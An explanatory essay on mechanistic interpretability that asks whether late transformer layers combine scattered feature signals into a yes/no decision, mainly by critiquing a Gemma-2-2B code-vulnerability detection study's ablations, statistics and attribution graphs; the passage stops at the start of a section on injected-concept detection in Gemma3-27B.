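# Do late layers of a neural network combine scattered feature signals into one detection decision?

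## What it means for late layers to combine signals into a decision

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Its researchers want to know how a language model detects something, such as a security flaw in a C function or a harmful request that it then refuses. They usually find many separate signals inside the model, each carrying a small part of the evidence, which the model has to combine into a single answer somewhere on the way to its output. One hypothesis is that a few late layers collect these scattered signals and turn them into a firm yes or no. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) proposed roughly this for a small Google model that classifies code as vulnerable or safe.

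Every transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, adds up its internal signals because of how it is built. This makes the hypothesis that late layers combine signals into a decision sound almost obviously true, but the hypothesis only has content if it claims that late layers do more than this addition.

### How a transformer arrives at yes or no

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, the model that Al Atiiq and colleagues studied, has 26 layers, and each of its vectors has 2,304 entries. Because models differ in their number of layers, it helps to describe a layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth. Layer 13 of 26, for example, is at 50% depth.

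Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions through heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in Gemma-2-2B. Each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and copies a weighted mix of what those positions hold into the current position. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function was max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An MLP is therefore a natural place to look for a threshold, since it can block evidence below some level and let stronger evidence through.

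Neither part overwrites the vector. Attention and the MLP each compute an output and add it to what is already there. The running total at a position is the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare to a shared memory that every layer can draw on and add to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to this:

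final vector = starting vector + (attention output + MLP output), summed over all layers

A language model answers by predicting the next token, so for a yes/no question the answer depends on the final vector at the last position. The model rescales this vector (the normalisation step) and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Only two of these scores matter here. The decision margin is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No":

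margin = (w · h) / ρ

Here h is the final vector at the last position, w is the output weights for "Yes" minus those for "No" (with the model's fixed normalisation weights folded in), and ρ is the overall size of h. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the same quantity as a projection of the residual stream onto a single direction. A margin of zero means the two answers are equally likely. A margin of 2 makes "Yes" about seven times as likely as "No", and any negative margin makes "No" more likely. If the margin is negative when the input contains no evidence either way, "No" is the model's default answer.

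### Signals, and the tools for studying them

A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, or a unit learned by an analysis tool, that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a bounds check in code. Researchers study features rather than individual neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model fits more features into a vector than the vector has entries by letting them overlap a little. Barez and colleagues point out that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to several properties for other reasons.

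Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the packing. An SAE is a small additional network that rewrites one of the model's vectors as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many entries at once. The resulting entries often respond to something a person can name. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation. It uses a sparse dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it shows how a layer produces new features from the ones it received. With transcoders at many layers, a researcher can draw a graph of features feeding other features, which is a good place to look for signals being combined.

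Both tools only approximate the model. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer transformer. The altered network predicted the same most likely next token as the original for only about half of the prompts. So a feature graph is more useful for deciding where to experiment than for establishing what the model does.

Ablation is the bluntest experiment. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the model's behaviour degrades. If it degrades, the behaviour depended on the component, at least for the prompts tested. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the component was unimportant, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case where other components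 compensated for about 70% of the removed component's contribution.

Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. Copying from a run with the behaviour into a run without it shows whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction shows whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different findings. For example, suppose a late component C becomes active only if both A and B are active. Restoring A alone then does nothing, since B is still missing, while breaking A alone is enough to deactivate C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough to activate it, but breaking A has no effect while B is active. A finer variant, path patching, changes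 only what one component receives from another, so it can show which connection carries an effect.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Sawant and Krejčí call probes thermometers, which seems about right. If a probe predicts the property accurately, the information is present at that layer, but only an intervention can determine whether any later layer uses it.

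The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would output if the remaining layers were skipped. Like a probe, it is correlational. It can also be inaccurate at middle layers, which may hold information in a format that does not fit the output matrix.

### Addition without a special layer

The margin is a weighted sum of the entries of the final vector, and the final vector is a sum of component outputs. The margin is therefore also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP, and one for the starting vector. Each term is a number of points for or against "Yes". Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution.

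The null model for everything that follows is that partial signals add up to a decision without any component that collects them. For example, thirty heads might each contribute a little towards "Yes", and the total might happen to exceed zero. Dividing the sum by ρ makes the terms depend on each other slightly, since every component affects the overall size of the vector. But ρ is positive and divides the whole sum, so it cannot turn a "Yes" into a "No".

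Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that a language model recalls facts in roughly this way, by adding up separate contributions. Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, including Rome and Italy, regardless of which fact about the Colosseum is needed. Other heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, with little regard to the subject. A third group of heads does some of both, and MLPs also raise the scores of many countries. Italy gets the highest total because all of these components raise its score. Each contribution is often too weak or too unselective to give the right answer alone, but adding them is enough, so the model doesn't need a separate component to check which answers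 they have in common. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the additive motif.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most complete accounting of a choice between exactly two answers. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label. The contributions of all heads and MLPs added up to the model's actual margin between the two labels with an average error of 0.045 nats (for a margin between two tokens, nats and logits are the same unit). No head contributed more than 0.2 nats. When they switched the classes in the prompt, the margin moved by 1.33 nats, and it took 14 heads to account for half of that movement and 46 to account for 80%. Gao and Gao conclude that no single responsible head can exist at these sizes.

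The same split works for features. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks a margin of 4.31 logits into the contribution of each feature at each layer, holding the normalisation fixed, and these contributions add up to within 0.04 of the true value.

Under the null model, only the last part of the computation, from a given set of features to the margin, has to be purely additive. Early and middle layers can still do any amount of nonlinear work to produce a feature such as "this buffer has no length check". Whether a late layer "integrates" therefore depends partly on which signals one takes as the starting point.

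### Three toy detectors

The late component differs from plain addition only if it does more to the signals than add them. A small worked example shows what that could look like and how hard it can be to notice.

Take a model that looks for suspicious features in a text. With no such features the margin is −1.5, so the default answer is "No". Each feature that is present supplies 0.4 of evidence. In the *pure sum*, every feature adds its 0.4 straight to the margin, so that n features give −1.5 + 0.4n. In the *integrator*, the features have no direct effect on the margin. A late unit adds them up, subtracts 1.2, discards anything below zero and multiplies the rest by four:

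margin = −1.5 + 4 × max(0, 0.4n − 1.2)

| Features present | Pure sum | Integrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| 4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| 6 | +0.9 | +3.3 |

Both detectors switch from "No" to "Yes" at four features, so they give the same answer on every input, but their margins differ. Going from three features to five raises the chance of "Yes", counting only the two answers, from 43% to 62% in the pure sum and from 18% to 85% in the integrator. In the pure sum, each feature adds 0.4 to the margin regardless of how many others are present. In the integrator, the first three features add nothing, and each one after that adds 1.6.

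Suppose a researcher tests both detectors on texts that all contain exactly four features, and removes one feature at a time. Detection drops from 100% to zero in both, whichever feature is removed. In the pure sum, each feature therefore seems to determine the decision by itself, even though removing it only lowered the margin from +0.1 to −0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes/no accuracy can make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters, because it happens to push the total over the threshold. It can also hide a large contributor that falls just short of doing so. They recommend the logit difference, which is the margin, as the measure to trust most.

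Removing the late unit is more informative. The integrator then returns −1.5 for every text, no matter how many features the text contains. The pure sum has no component whose removal would make its output the same for every text.

This method cannot distinguish an integrator from a *relay*, in which a late component adds up the features and passes the total on unchanged. In a relay, the features again have no direct effect on the margin, and the margins match the pure sum in every row of the table. Removing the late component still returns every text's margin to −1.5, as it does in the integrator, so the component is necessary even though it computes only the sum.

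Relays occur in real models. Gao and Gao found that in Qwen3-4B, about ninety attention heads in earlier layers matched the new sentence to the examples and brought the right label to the last position. Heads in the last six layers then directly contributed 1.12 of the 1.33 change in the margin, but much of what they did was turn that information into scores, so their direct contributions alone don't show that the decision happens there. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a related shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching the position where the prompt displays a value controls the answer early in the network, and patching the position where the model gives its answer controls it later. The two have equal effect at 79% of depth. Part of this shift occurs because information from elsewhere in the prompt has to reach the last position by the final layer, so late layers would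 look important even if they added no computation of their own.

### Five tests

With the toy detectors in mind, the hypothesis can be broken into five claims, each of which an experiment could contradict.

*Convergence* requires that many different signals feed the same late component. Twenty copies of one signal do not count, because together they only make that signal stronger. Path patching can test for convergence directly, and a graph of transcoder features can suggest where to try it. Every late component takes the whole residual stream as input, which contains everything that earlier layers have added, so even a component with no role in the decision will have many incoming connections. The candidate therefore has to be compared with others at a similar depth and stand out from them. The relay and the integrator both pass this test. In the pure sum, the features meet only in the final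 readout.

*Added computation* requires that the late component does more than sum its inputs. The simplest example is a threshold. Other examples are a rule that needs two kinds of evidence at once and a signal that cancels the rest. To test for added computation, researchers present the signals separately and then together, and compare the joint effect with the total of the separate ones. The integrator passes this test and the relay fails it. Researchers have to measure these effects on the margin because probabilities don't change linearly with logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. A pure sum plotted as a probability can therefore look as though it had a threshold.

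The location of the extra computation also matters. The Qwen circuit contains a gate. If no label has appeared twice in the prompt, the heads that look up labels attend to the first token instead, and the model favours neither label. This gate does more than add signals. However, the signal that controls it forms early in the network and switches the lookup on or off before there is any evidence to combine, so a gate of this kind does not support a hypothesis about late integration.

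A *bottleneck* is a component that controls the decision regardless of the evidence. Setting it to its state on a positive input should change the answer to "Yes" even when the text contains no evidence, and setting it to its state on a negative input should change the answer to "No" even when the text contains plenty. The relay and the integrator both pass this test. The Qwen circuit does not, at least at the level of single heads, since the largest effect from removing any one head was 0.14, compared with a margin of about 1.3. The circuit also has several routes to the output. A quarter to a third of the contribution from twenty of the lookup heads went through late attention heads, about 40% went through late MLPs, and the rest reached the scores directly.

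If a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at the last position just before the output, the answer must change to match in any transformer, because the output matrix receives nothing else. The same result is nearly guaranteed slightly earlier in the network. A patched vector also carries everything that earlier layers put into it, so a large effect at some layer shows that the decisive information had arrived by then, but not which layer produced it. The bottleneck test therefore applies to the output of a particular component, such as one MLP or a named group of heads, and the fair comparison is with a random group of the same size from the same layers. Gao and Gao made this comparison for the lookup heads. Removing twenty of them reduced the margin by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02.

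*Specificity* concerns the kind of damage that an ablation does. It can be described with the hit rate, which is the share of positive cases that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative cases that it flags. In the pure sum, the −1.5 starting point could consist of −2.5 from one part of the network and a constant +1.0 from a late component whose output does not depend on the evidence. Removing that component would lower every margin by 1.0. Texts with three, four and five features would then score −1.3, −0.9 and −0.5, so the model would answer "No" to all of them and the hit rate would fall from 100% to zero.

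On the hit rate alone, the researcher seems to have found the heart of the detector. But the scores are still in the right order, and moving the cut-off from 0 to −1.0 brings back every correct answer. The ablation only pushed the model towards its default. When the integrator loses its late unit, by contrast, every text scores −1.5 and no cut-off can separate them. To pass the specificity test, then, an ablation has to destroy the difference between positive and negative cases. A fall in the hit rate says little about this unless the false-alarm rate, or better the margins themselves, come with it. (Barez and colleagues use "specificity" for a neighbouring requirement, that an intervention should leave unrelated behaviours alone. That is worth checking too, since damage to a layer that the model needs for everything will also ruin detection.)

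*Commitment* requires that later layers do not reverse the result. If the integrator outputs +1.7 and a later layer regularly subtracts 2, the final answer is "No", and the integrator's output was only one input to a decision made after it. Some opposition from later layers is normal and should not count as a failure. In Qwen3-4B, the last MLPs contributed 0.25 against the swing of 1.33. About two dozen upper-layer heads opposed whichever label had appeared most recently, and removing them nearly tripled the margin. These components shrink the result without changing its sign.

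The logit lens is a quick way to check for commitment. It computes a provisional margin after every layer, showing whether the sign ever changes again. An early sign is hard to interpret, though, because the output matrix may not fit the format of a middle layer. A firmer check is to patch in the component's output from a case with the opposite answer, run the remaining layers as usual, and see whether the final answer switches too.

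## Code vulnerability detection in Gemma-2-2B

Al Atiiq and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small general-purpose language model, decides whether a C or C++ function contains a security flaw. They took 472 functions, half of them vulnerable, from PrimeVul, a public collection of code from open-source projects. The flaws fall into nine broad classes, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after freeing it. The model classified the functions without further training while the researchers recorded activity in all 26 layers. They concluded that layers 10 and 11 work as a "Vulnerability Assertor" that combines weak signs of risk from earlier layers into a verdict.

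This is the integrator from the toy example, now proposed for a real model and a practical task. But the experiments test little of this proposal, and the most striking ablation result fits it poorly.

### How the study arrived at an assertor

Al Atiiq and colleagues began with attention. For each head, they compared functions that the model had correctly called vulnerable with functions that it had correctly called safe:

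score = (m_vul − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vul)

Here m is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over a group of functions, and H is the entropy of its attention, which is lower when the head concentrates on fewer tokens. A negative score means that the head's attention is more concentrated when the input is safe code than when it is vulnerable code. The five top-ranked heads scored between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" and suggest that they respond to good practice, such as bounds checks. On this account, the model classifies code as vulnerable when these heads do not respond.

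For MLP neurons, they used a simpler selectivity score, which is a neuron's average activation on vulnerable functions minus its average on safe ones. They calculated it in layers 6, 7, 10 and 11, and singled out the 20 highest-scoring neurons in layer 7 as carrying the vulnerability signal.

They then ran ablations, in which they replaced the activations of each of those four layers with their average over the dataset, set the 20 neurons to zero, and switched off individual heads. In a patching experiment, they averaged activations over safe functions and injected the result into the model while it read vulnerable ones. Injecting it in layers 0 to 9 changed fewer than 20% of answers to "safe". The effect peaked at layer 14, where more than 45% changed. Changing answers from "safe" to "vulnerable" took a much stronger injection.

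The assertor hypothesis is an attempt to explain these findings together. Under this hypothesis, information flowing through the model is neutral or leans towards "safe" by default. The neurons in layer 7 detect isolated signs of risk, and layers 10 and 11 combine these into what the paper calls "a cohesive semantic judgment". Without that step, the signs of risk never lead to a detection. The main evidence is that after layer 11 was removed, the model still recognised 6.0% of the vulnerable functions it had previously caught, but 64.9% of the safe ones.

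The study doesn't test the hypothesis's central claim, that layer 11 combines signals from the 20 neurons in layer 7. Path patching could have shown whether layer 11 uses the output of those neurons, and whether their joint effect on it differs from the sum of their separate effects. Without that experiment, it is a conjecture that the signals converge in layer 11, and also that the layer computes anything beyond their sum.

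### Three locations for one decision

Layers 10 and 11, which Al Atiiq and colleagues call "middle-late", lie at about 40% of the model's depth, with 14 of its 26 layers after them. If these two layers do determine the answer, the study is evidence for a decision in the middle of the network.

The paper also places the decision in other layers. It describes layer 14, at 54% depth, as the critical layer for the decision, based on the patching results, and assigns the "Vulnerability Decision" to layers 20 to 25, based on a graph of active features. Each location comes from a different measurement, and the study does not link them. They may be compatible if a verdict forms in layers 10 and 11, has its greatest influence by layer 14 and becomes an output word after layer 20.

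The ablations can't settle the question because they cover only four layers. Al Atiiq and colleagues focused on these because activity peaked there. They did not ablate layer 14, any layer from 20 to 25, or a layer they expected to be unimportant. Removing layer 11 did great damage, but removing layer 4 or 17 might have done as much.

The patching peak is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the method as activation steering and reports results for different steering strengths, which suggests that the researchers added a scaled vector to the stream instead of replacing what was there. The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a vector of fixed size makes up less and less of the total. It also has fewer layers left in which to take effect. An effect that rises and then falls with depth could therefore arise even if no layer in the middle were special. (Patching has more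 general limits too, since a patch that changes the answer need not have done so by the model's usual route.)

### Two opposite defaults

The paper contradicts itself about the model's default answer. According to its discussion of the safety detectors, the model defaults to "vulnerable" whenever it detects no familiar signs of safety. According to its discussion of the assertor, the default is neutral or "safe", and the model needs layer 11 to output anything else.

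These accounts predict different things. If the safety heads suppress a default answer of "vulnerable", then switching one off should make the model flag more safe functions and still flag the vulnerable ones. The published ablation table includes one of the five heads, the second head in layer 0. Switching it off hardly changed the model's accuracy on safe functions, which was still 95.1%, but cut its detection of vulnerable functions from 100% to 61.5%. This is nearly the opposite of what should happen if the head detects safety. The table has no results for the two heads in layers 5 and 7, which the paper treats as the core of the mechanism.

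A default of "safe" fits most of the ablations better. It would also match how other code models behave on this dataset. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul and tested models on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. After further training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, called both functions safe in 88.3% of pairs. But that training included about 32 safe functions for every vulnerable one, so a lean towards "safe" was to be expected. Gemma-2-2B had no such training, and its default could depend heavily on the wording of the question. Research on injected concepts in the larger Gemma3-27B offers better evidence for a default answer. In that model, particular gate features maintain the default until evidence switches them off.

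### Hits, false alarms and d′

Applying the specificity test to layer 11 takes the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate. A measure from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), separates the ability to tell two groups apart from the willingness to say "vulnerable":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z-score of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. A detector with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. If it flagged less code overall but told the two groups apart equally well, it might have 50% hits and 2% false alarms, and its d′ would still be about 2. A d′ of zero means that the detector flags both groups equally often, and a negative d′ means that it flags safe code more often than vulnerable code.

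The table below gives the full ablation results from Al Atiiq and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated here from their figures, assuming that every wrong answer about a safe function was "vulnerable".

| Component removed | Overall accuracy (change) | Vulnerable functions correct (hits) | Safe functions correct | False alarms | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | undefined |
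| Layer 6 | 76.4% (−23.6) | 27.7% | 94.6% | 5.4% | 1.0 |
| Layer 7 | 51.2% (−48.8) | 19.3% | 63.1% | 36.9% | −0.5 |
| Layer 10 | 75.7% (−24.3) | 19.3% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| Layer 11 | 48.9% (−51.1) | 6.0% | 64.9% | 35.1% | −1.2 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 82.3% (−17.7) | 50.6% | 94.1% | 5.9% | 1.6 |
| Second head in layer 0 | 85.9% (−14.1) | 61.5% | 95.1% | 4.9% | 1.9 |

With layer 11 removed, the model flagged 6.0% of the vulnerable functions and 35.1% of the safe ones. The paper describes this removal as "effectively blinding the model to vulnerabilities", but a blinded model would flag vulnerable and safe functions equally often. If it also defaulted to "safe", both rates would be close to zero, as in the toy integrator without its late unit. More than a third of the safe functions, all of which the intact model had classified correctly, apparently switched to "vulnerable" when the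 supposed source of "vulnerable" verdicts was missing. The loss of an assertor doesn't predict this reversed discrimination.

Removing layer 10 had a different effect. The model still flagged 19.3% of vulnerable functions and 3.1% of safe ones, which looks more like a shift towards answering "safe" by default, with some ability left to tell the two apart. The hypothesis treats layers 10 and 11 as a single unit, but in the table the results for layer 10 resemble those for layer 6, and the results for layer 11 resemble those for layer 7. This doesn't match the paper's grouping, in which layers 6 and 7 encode features and layers 10 and 11 produce the decision.

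A real reversal would mean that, with layer 11 averaged out, the rest of the network pushes safe functions towards "vulnerable" more strongly than it pushes vulnerable ones. Layer 11 would normally outweigh this tendency. It would still matter a great deal, but it would be counteracting the other layers rather than combining their evidence into a decision.

A more mundane explanation is that some outputs were neither "vulnerable" nor "safe". A damaged model may produce something else, and a program that checks for the right label would count that as an error. The paper doesn't give the prompt or the rule for scoring such outputs. If all the errors on safe functions without layer 11 were invalid outputs, the model would have answered "safe" for about two thirds of these functions and given no valid answer for the rest. The true false-alarm rate would then be zero, and the reversal would disappear.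 This would be compatible with an assertor, but it would also mean that the model needs layer 11 to produce usable answers. The fall in detection would then be much weaker evidence about how the model detects vulnerabilities.

If the researchers instead compared the two labels' scores directly, invalid outputs could not have occurred, and the reversal needs explaining. They recorded the output score distributions, so they should be able to find out.

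### Selecting only the correct answers

Al Atiiq and colleagues ran the ablations only on functions that the intact model had classified correctly, so the baseline is 100% by construction and doesn't mean that Gemma-2-2B is a perfect detector.

The paper doesn't report the size of this subset, but it can be inferred from the percentages. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on vulnerable and on safe functions, and only a mix of about 27% vulnerable and 73% safe reproduces the published figures. With 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, every number in the table matches to within 0.1 percentage point. At layer 11, for example, the percentages correspond to 5 of 83 vulnerable functions and 144 of 222 safe functions classified correctly. With these sample sizes, the 95% interval for the layer's d′ runs from about −1.6 to −0.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the negative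 sign.

If the subset includes every function that the model got right, the intact model found 83 of the 236 vulnerable functions (about 35%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the 236 safe ones (about 6%), which gives a d′ of about 1.2. The headline result, a fall in detection from 100% to 6%, therefore applies only to the third of vulnerable functions that the model detected. The study explains how the model reaches those correct answers and leaves out the 153 vulnerable functions that it missed.

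Those missing functions also affect how to read the reversal. In the subset, a function is vulnerable if and only if the intact model called it vulnerable, so the table cannot show whether the reversal is relative to the truth or to the model's original answers. If the model without layer 11 flags 35% of everything it used to call safe, including the 153 vulnerable functions it had missed, then over all 472 functions it would flag about 25% of the vulnerable ones and 33% of the safe ones, giving a d′ of around −0.25. In that case, the reversal would mostly be relative to the model's earlier answers and only weakly related to actual vulnerability.

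Testing only functions that the model classified correctly can also produce the asymmetry that suggested an assertor. If the scores of vulnerable and safe functions follow bell curves of the same width, and the cut-off yields 35% hits and 6% false alarms, then the vulnerable functions that the model catches lie on average 0.7 standard deviations above the cut-off. The safe functions that it gets right lie on average 1.7 below it. Among these correct cases, lowering all scores by one standard deviation reduces the hit rate from 100% to about 24% and causes no false alarms. Unbiased random noise of the same size would turn 28% of the hits into misses but only 10% of the correct "safe" answers into false alarms. Nearly any damage to the model should therefore hurt the detection of vulnerable functions more than the recognition of safe ones, so the asymmetry alone is poor evidence that the damaged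 layer has a special role in asserting vulnerability.

### Signals that may measure length

Vulnerable functions tend to be longer and more complicated than safe ones, and several of the study's measurements respond to length.

The clearest case is the count of active units, which led Al Atiiq and colleagues to focus on layers 6, 7, 10 and 11. They report average counts of roughly 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. A vector in Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 entries, so these counts must be summed over many token positions, and they grow with the length of the function even if the model treats every token alike. The researchers also compared the overall size of the activations, which was generally indistinguishable between the two groups from layer 4 to layer 23. It would be odd for vulnerable code to need far more computation in the middle layers without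 affecting activation size there, but this makes sense if the count of active units mainly reflects the number of tokens.

The score behind the safety detectors has a similar problem, because it can depend on the length of the function. A head's attention weights add up to one, and in a longer function they can be spread over more tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly, regardless of the code's content, has an entropy of ln 200 over 200 tokens and ln 400 over 400 tokens, which is 0.69 higher. If vulnerable functions were twice as long as safe ones, this head would score about −0.35 and look like a safety detector. The five heads in the study scored between −0.41 and −0.49. Real heads don't attend evenly, so this example doesn't show that length explains their scores, but the study should have ruled this out.

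Length is a known problem with PrimeVul. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 simple properties of each function, such as its number of loops. It did about as well as the best language model they had trained for the task, with F1 scores, which balance missed flaws against false alarms, of 20.3 and 20.7 out of 100. A classifier given only the number of local variables reached more than 90% of the 23-property classifier's score. When code changed between versions, changes in these properties explained 25% to 42% of the variation in the answers of three smaller models, but almost none for two models with about 7 billion parameters. A neuron that is more active on vulnerable functions in this dataset may therefore be responding to size. Zeroing 20 such neurons would reduce the number of "vulnerable"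 answers, as Al Atiiq and colleagues observed, even if none of them represented a flaw.

Code models represent more than the length of a function. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, trained probes on eight code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters to distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones. At the best layers, the probes ranked a random vulnerable function above a random safe one about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the influence of length from the activations left this almost unchanged. When each vulnerable function was compared with its own repaired version, the vulnerable one lay further along a common direction in 87% to 88% of pairs. The models seem to represent which of two versions is riskier much better than whether a single function is vulnerable.

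Their results by layer also bear on the hypothesis. If late layers combined scattered signs of risk into a decision, that decision should be easier to read with a probe there. In seven of the eight models, the probes did best between layers 7 and 19 and had declined by layer 27, the deepest layer reported in the length-controlled test. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B, where the probes did best at layer 27, but this model is much deeper, with 48 layers. The evidence is indirect because the models were not asked to judge the code, and they might form a decision only when a prompt calls for one.

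*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also provides indirect evidence against the assertor hypothesis. In the language model it examines, a general distinction between secure and insecure code appears earlier than distinctions between specific types of flaw, which emerge around layers 20 to 25. The hypothesis requires roughly the reverse order, with specific signs of risk appearing before the general judgment.

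### Why the graph narrows

Al Atiiq and colleagues support their account with an attribution graph, which traces how active features influence one another and the final output. The graph covers a single function, which contains an infinite loop and writes past the end of a buffer. It has 414 active nodes in layer 0 and only 19 in layer 25. They interpret this drop as convergence from many syntactic details in the early layers to a decision at the end.

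Most graphs of this type would narrow in later layers, whatever the model was doing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build them. Each feature node has a layer and a token position, and it can receive input only from earlier layers, at the same position or earlier ones. The researcher chooses an output position, normally the last, and prunes nodes that have little influence on it. In layer 0, features at every position can influence the answer, because many layers of attention remain to carry information to the last position. After the final layer's attention, no information moves between positions, so a transcoder feature in that layer can affect the answer only if it is at the last position.

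The number of positions that can contribute therefore shrinks to one because of how the graph is built. The published drawing of the graph shows 21 input tokens with connections. Dividing the 414 nodes in layer 0 by 21 positions gives about 20 per position, while layer 25 has 19 at its single position. If the full prompt had more than 21 tokens, the average in layer 0 was lower. On these figures, the number of active features per position does not fall noticeably between the first layer and the last.

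The paper's claim that vulnerability detection uses "only 16% of model capacity" has a similar weakness. The figure is the share of nodes that were active in the same graph (1,597 of 9,944), which doesn't measure the model's capacity because node counts depend on how the graph is built and pruned. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning with their default settings typically removes about nine in ten nodes, whatever the prompt. The current defaults in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the software for drawing such graphs, cap the number of feature nodes at 7,500 and keep those that account for 80% of the influence on the output.

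The graph also leaves out part of the proposed mechanism. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did or whether a head detected a bounds check.

Narrowing is persuasive partly because many people already expect late layers to make decisions, and they can mistake this expectation for evidence. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool that uses an AI model to explain attribution graphs in plain language. The tool then checks each claim in the explanation. It compares numerical claims directly with the data and uses the same AI model to judge more abstract ones. In one published example, about a model completing a sentence on the capital of France, the explanation described the late layers as a "decision-making hub" where all earlier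 information converges. The tool marked this claim as verified because it matched the "general principle" that late layers synthesise information. It also cited supporting data, but this was itself a generic statement that these layers synthesise what came before.

The check tested the claim against a common belief about transformers, so the claim would presumably have passed for almost any graph. Of the 46 claims in these circuit overviews, 45 passed. Eidt and Feldhus also ran ablations, and removing the features and paths in their graphs changed the output far more than removing random ones. This shows that the graphs contain influential components, but not that the late ones are a hub.

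### Controls that would test the assertor

Many of these problems come from comparing unrelated functions. PrimeVul helps to avoid them because it includes 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that share at least 80% of their text. Length and style are nearly constant within a pair, so a neuron or head that still distinguishes the two versions is much more likely to be responding to the flaw. Ding and colleagues also score three kinds of error separately: calling both versions vulnerable, calling both safe, and swapping the labels. Swaps were rare in the models they tested, at 2% or less after training on PrimeVul. They should rise sharply if removing layer 11 reverses discrimination, but if it only pushes the model towards "safe", the number of pairs with both versions called safe should rise instead.

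The ablations should include every function, including those the intact model misclassified, with the decision margin reported for each and invalid outputs counted separately. Asking both "Is this code vulnerable?" and "Is this code safe?" would show whether the default is a judgment about the code or a preference for a particular word.

For comparison with layer 11, the researchers should also ablate each of the 26 layers, treating attention and MLP outputs separately because the paper doesn't specify which activations it averaged. They should choose the 20 neurons in layer 7 on one half of the data, test them on the other, and compare them with random sets of 20 from the same layer. The paper should also report the graph's node counts per position and include graphs for prompts of similar length that require no judgment.

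Even with all of this, the study would show only that layer 11 matters for telling vulnerable code from safe code. To show that layer 11 combines signals from the layer 7 neurons, researchers would have to patch the paths from those neurons to layer 11, one at a time and then in groups. They would also have to copy layer 11's output for a vulnerable function into the model's run on the repaired version and see whether the model answers "vulnerable".

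## Detection of an injected concept in Gemma3-27B

Vulnerable and safe functions differ in length and style as well as in whether they contain a flaw, which made the ablations in Gemma-2-2B hard to interpret. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving the text unchanged and adding a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

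This circuit is the closest known match to the integrator. It differs from the proposed "assertor" in one important way, because many weak signals switch off a default "No" and no component supplies a "Yes".

### The injected-thought task

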